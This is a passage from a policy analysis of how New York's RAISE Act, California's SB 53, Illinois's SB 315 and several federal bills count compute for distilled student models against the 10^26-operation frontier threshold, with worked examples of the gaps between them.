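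The $5 million minimum would have exempted most of the students discussed so far. That amount pays for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, or about 7 × 10^24 at Heim and Koessler's estimate. The student in Cases A and B would cost half a million dollars at most, and its teacher is below 10^26 FLOP anyway. Llama 4 Maverick comes closer, since its 2.38 million chip-hours cost $4.8 million at $2 an hour and $7.1 million at $3. But its teacher, Behemoth, would have needed about 58 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the clause probably would not have covered Maverick either.

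The act's definition of knowledge distillation had several gaps. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

- **Capabilities.** The act didn't say how similar the two models had to be. R1's students came close to R1 in competition mathematics but fell well behind it on factual questions, so their developer could have argued either way.
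- **Size.** The teacher had to be larger than the student. Thinking Machines Lab's 8-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher of the same size, which the definition would not have covered.
- **Method.** On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning as much as supervised learning, so it was unclear whether the clause applied.
- **Chains.** The teacher had to be above 10^26 itself. A developer could have distilled a frontier model into a middle-sized one and then distilled that into a third model, which the clause would not have reached.

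The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on training such models. A company that made only student models would have needed about 20 of them, at just over $5 million each, to reach that total. A startup with $30 million in capital was exempt because it could not have spent that much. Burgher Gray's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, overlooks this condition when it warns that such a startup would have to write plans for preventing mass casualties after spending $5 million on distillation.

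### Why New York dropped it

Nobody seems to have publicly explained why the distillation clause in particular was removed. It disappeared when Governor Kathy Hochul had almost the whole act rewritten. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators then won back some stricter provisions, such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. The article lists a ban on releasing unsafe models and the use of compute cost to decide which companies the law covers among the sponsors' losses, but doesn't mention distillation.

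Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the old text and adopts California's definition of a frontier model. Its findings discuss transparency and incident reporting but give no reason for dropping the clause. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

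The general reason was consistency with California. An article in the National Law Review quotes the aim of creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", and Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the change as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". The simplest explanation is that the clause was dropped because SB 53 had nothing like it. Burgher Gray's objection can't have been the cause, since the firm published it after the replacement bill was before the Senate.

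The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, around 19 March 2026, so the clause may have formally been in force for about a week. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment also made company size depend on revenue, as in California. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. City & State points out that the old cost test would have reached heavily funded companies with little revenue, and Chinese companies, which tend to earn less. A company like that could now train a student above 10^26 operations without having to publish a risk plan.

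New York's amended act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law. The office could plausibly decide whether computing a teacher's logits is part of the training run. Bringing back the distillation clause would probably take a new statute, because the clause would add a second kind of frontier model.

### Illinois and the federal proposals

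Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's sentence on the original training run and later modifications, so it raises the same doubts about logits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and from 2028 also requires independent audits, but only of large companies that already have a frontier model. A company that left its teacher's logits out of its count and concluded that it was below the threshold would therefore not be audited.

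Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definition of a frontier model largely matches the states' definitions. Under the draft, the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would recommend each year from 2028 whether to update the definitions.

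On 23 July, the two representatives and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act. It counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". Elsewhere the bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" and gives releasing the weights as an example. Including this in a compute count is odd, since releasing weights takes no training. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for such modifications.

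The July bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even if distillation made dangerous abilities available with less compute. The bill sorts frontier developers by revenue and by spending on AI development, which it defines broadly enough to include the cost of training teachers and running them to produce data. But that spending matters only for a developer that already has a model above 10^26. A company could spend a billion dollars on teachers and have no duties for a student below the threshold, unless a teacher was itself a frontier model.

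None of the federal proposals had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked states from imposing their own duties in the areas it covers, but Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Transformer also describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators could judge a student by its abilities instead of its compute total, but a law that used a compute threshold to decide which models to evaluate would still need a rule for counting the teacher's compute.

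### Earlier federal rules and SB 1047

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes the order's definition, which doesn't mention synthetic data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A Commerce Department rule issued that month used the same threshold to restrict exports of the weights of advanced closed models, but the department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

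California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would in its final form have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. That test depended on inherited weights, so it wouldn't have covered a student trained from scratch. A May 2024 version would also have covered models trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect them to match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A student with a strong teacher might have met that test with far less compute, but legislators replaced it with a minimum cost.

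### Two students near the American threshold

The differences between these texts matter only for very large students. Suppose a student with 100 billion active parameters trains on 22 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Its teacher has 2 trillion active parameters and took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If the teacher scores every token, generation compute is 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the student's total under the generation-only rule is just over 10^26. If the teacher instead writes 500 billion of the tokens, generation takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the total is 1.5 × 10^25.

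| Text | Student taught from logits | Student taught from text |
|---|---|---|
| Generation-only rule with a 10^26 threshold | frontier model | not a frontier model |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 and July FRONTIER Act | unclear | not a frontier model |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | frontier model | frontier model |

Training either student would cost about $9 million to $21 million at the prices used above. That is well over the old RAISE Act's minimum, but the act would also have required the student's capabilities to be similar to the teacher's. Of the American laws and bills discussed here, only the old RAISE Act went beyond the generation-only rule by covering students because of how their teachers were trained. The current state laws and the July FRONTIER Act do not mention teachers and, on the more natural reading, count less compute than the generation-only rule does.

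The number of possible teachers trained with more than 10^26 operations is growing quickly. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado notes that Grok 3 became the first model to pass that threshold in February 2025. She cites Epoch AI's projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Partly because of distillation, she wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation define the frontier by what models can do.
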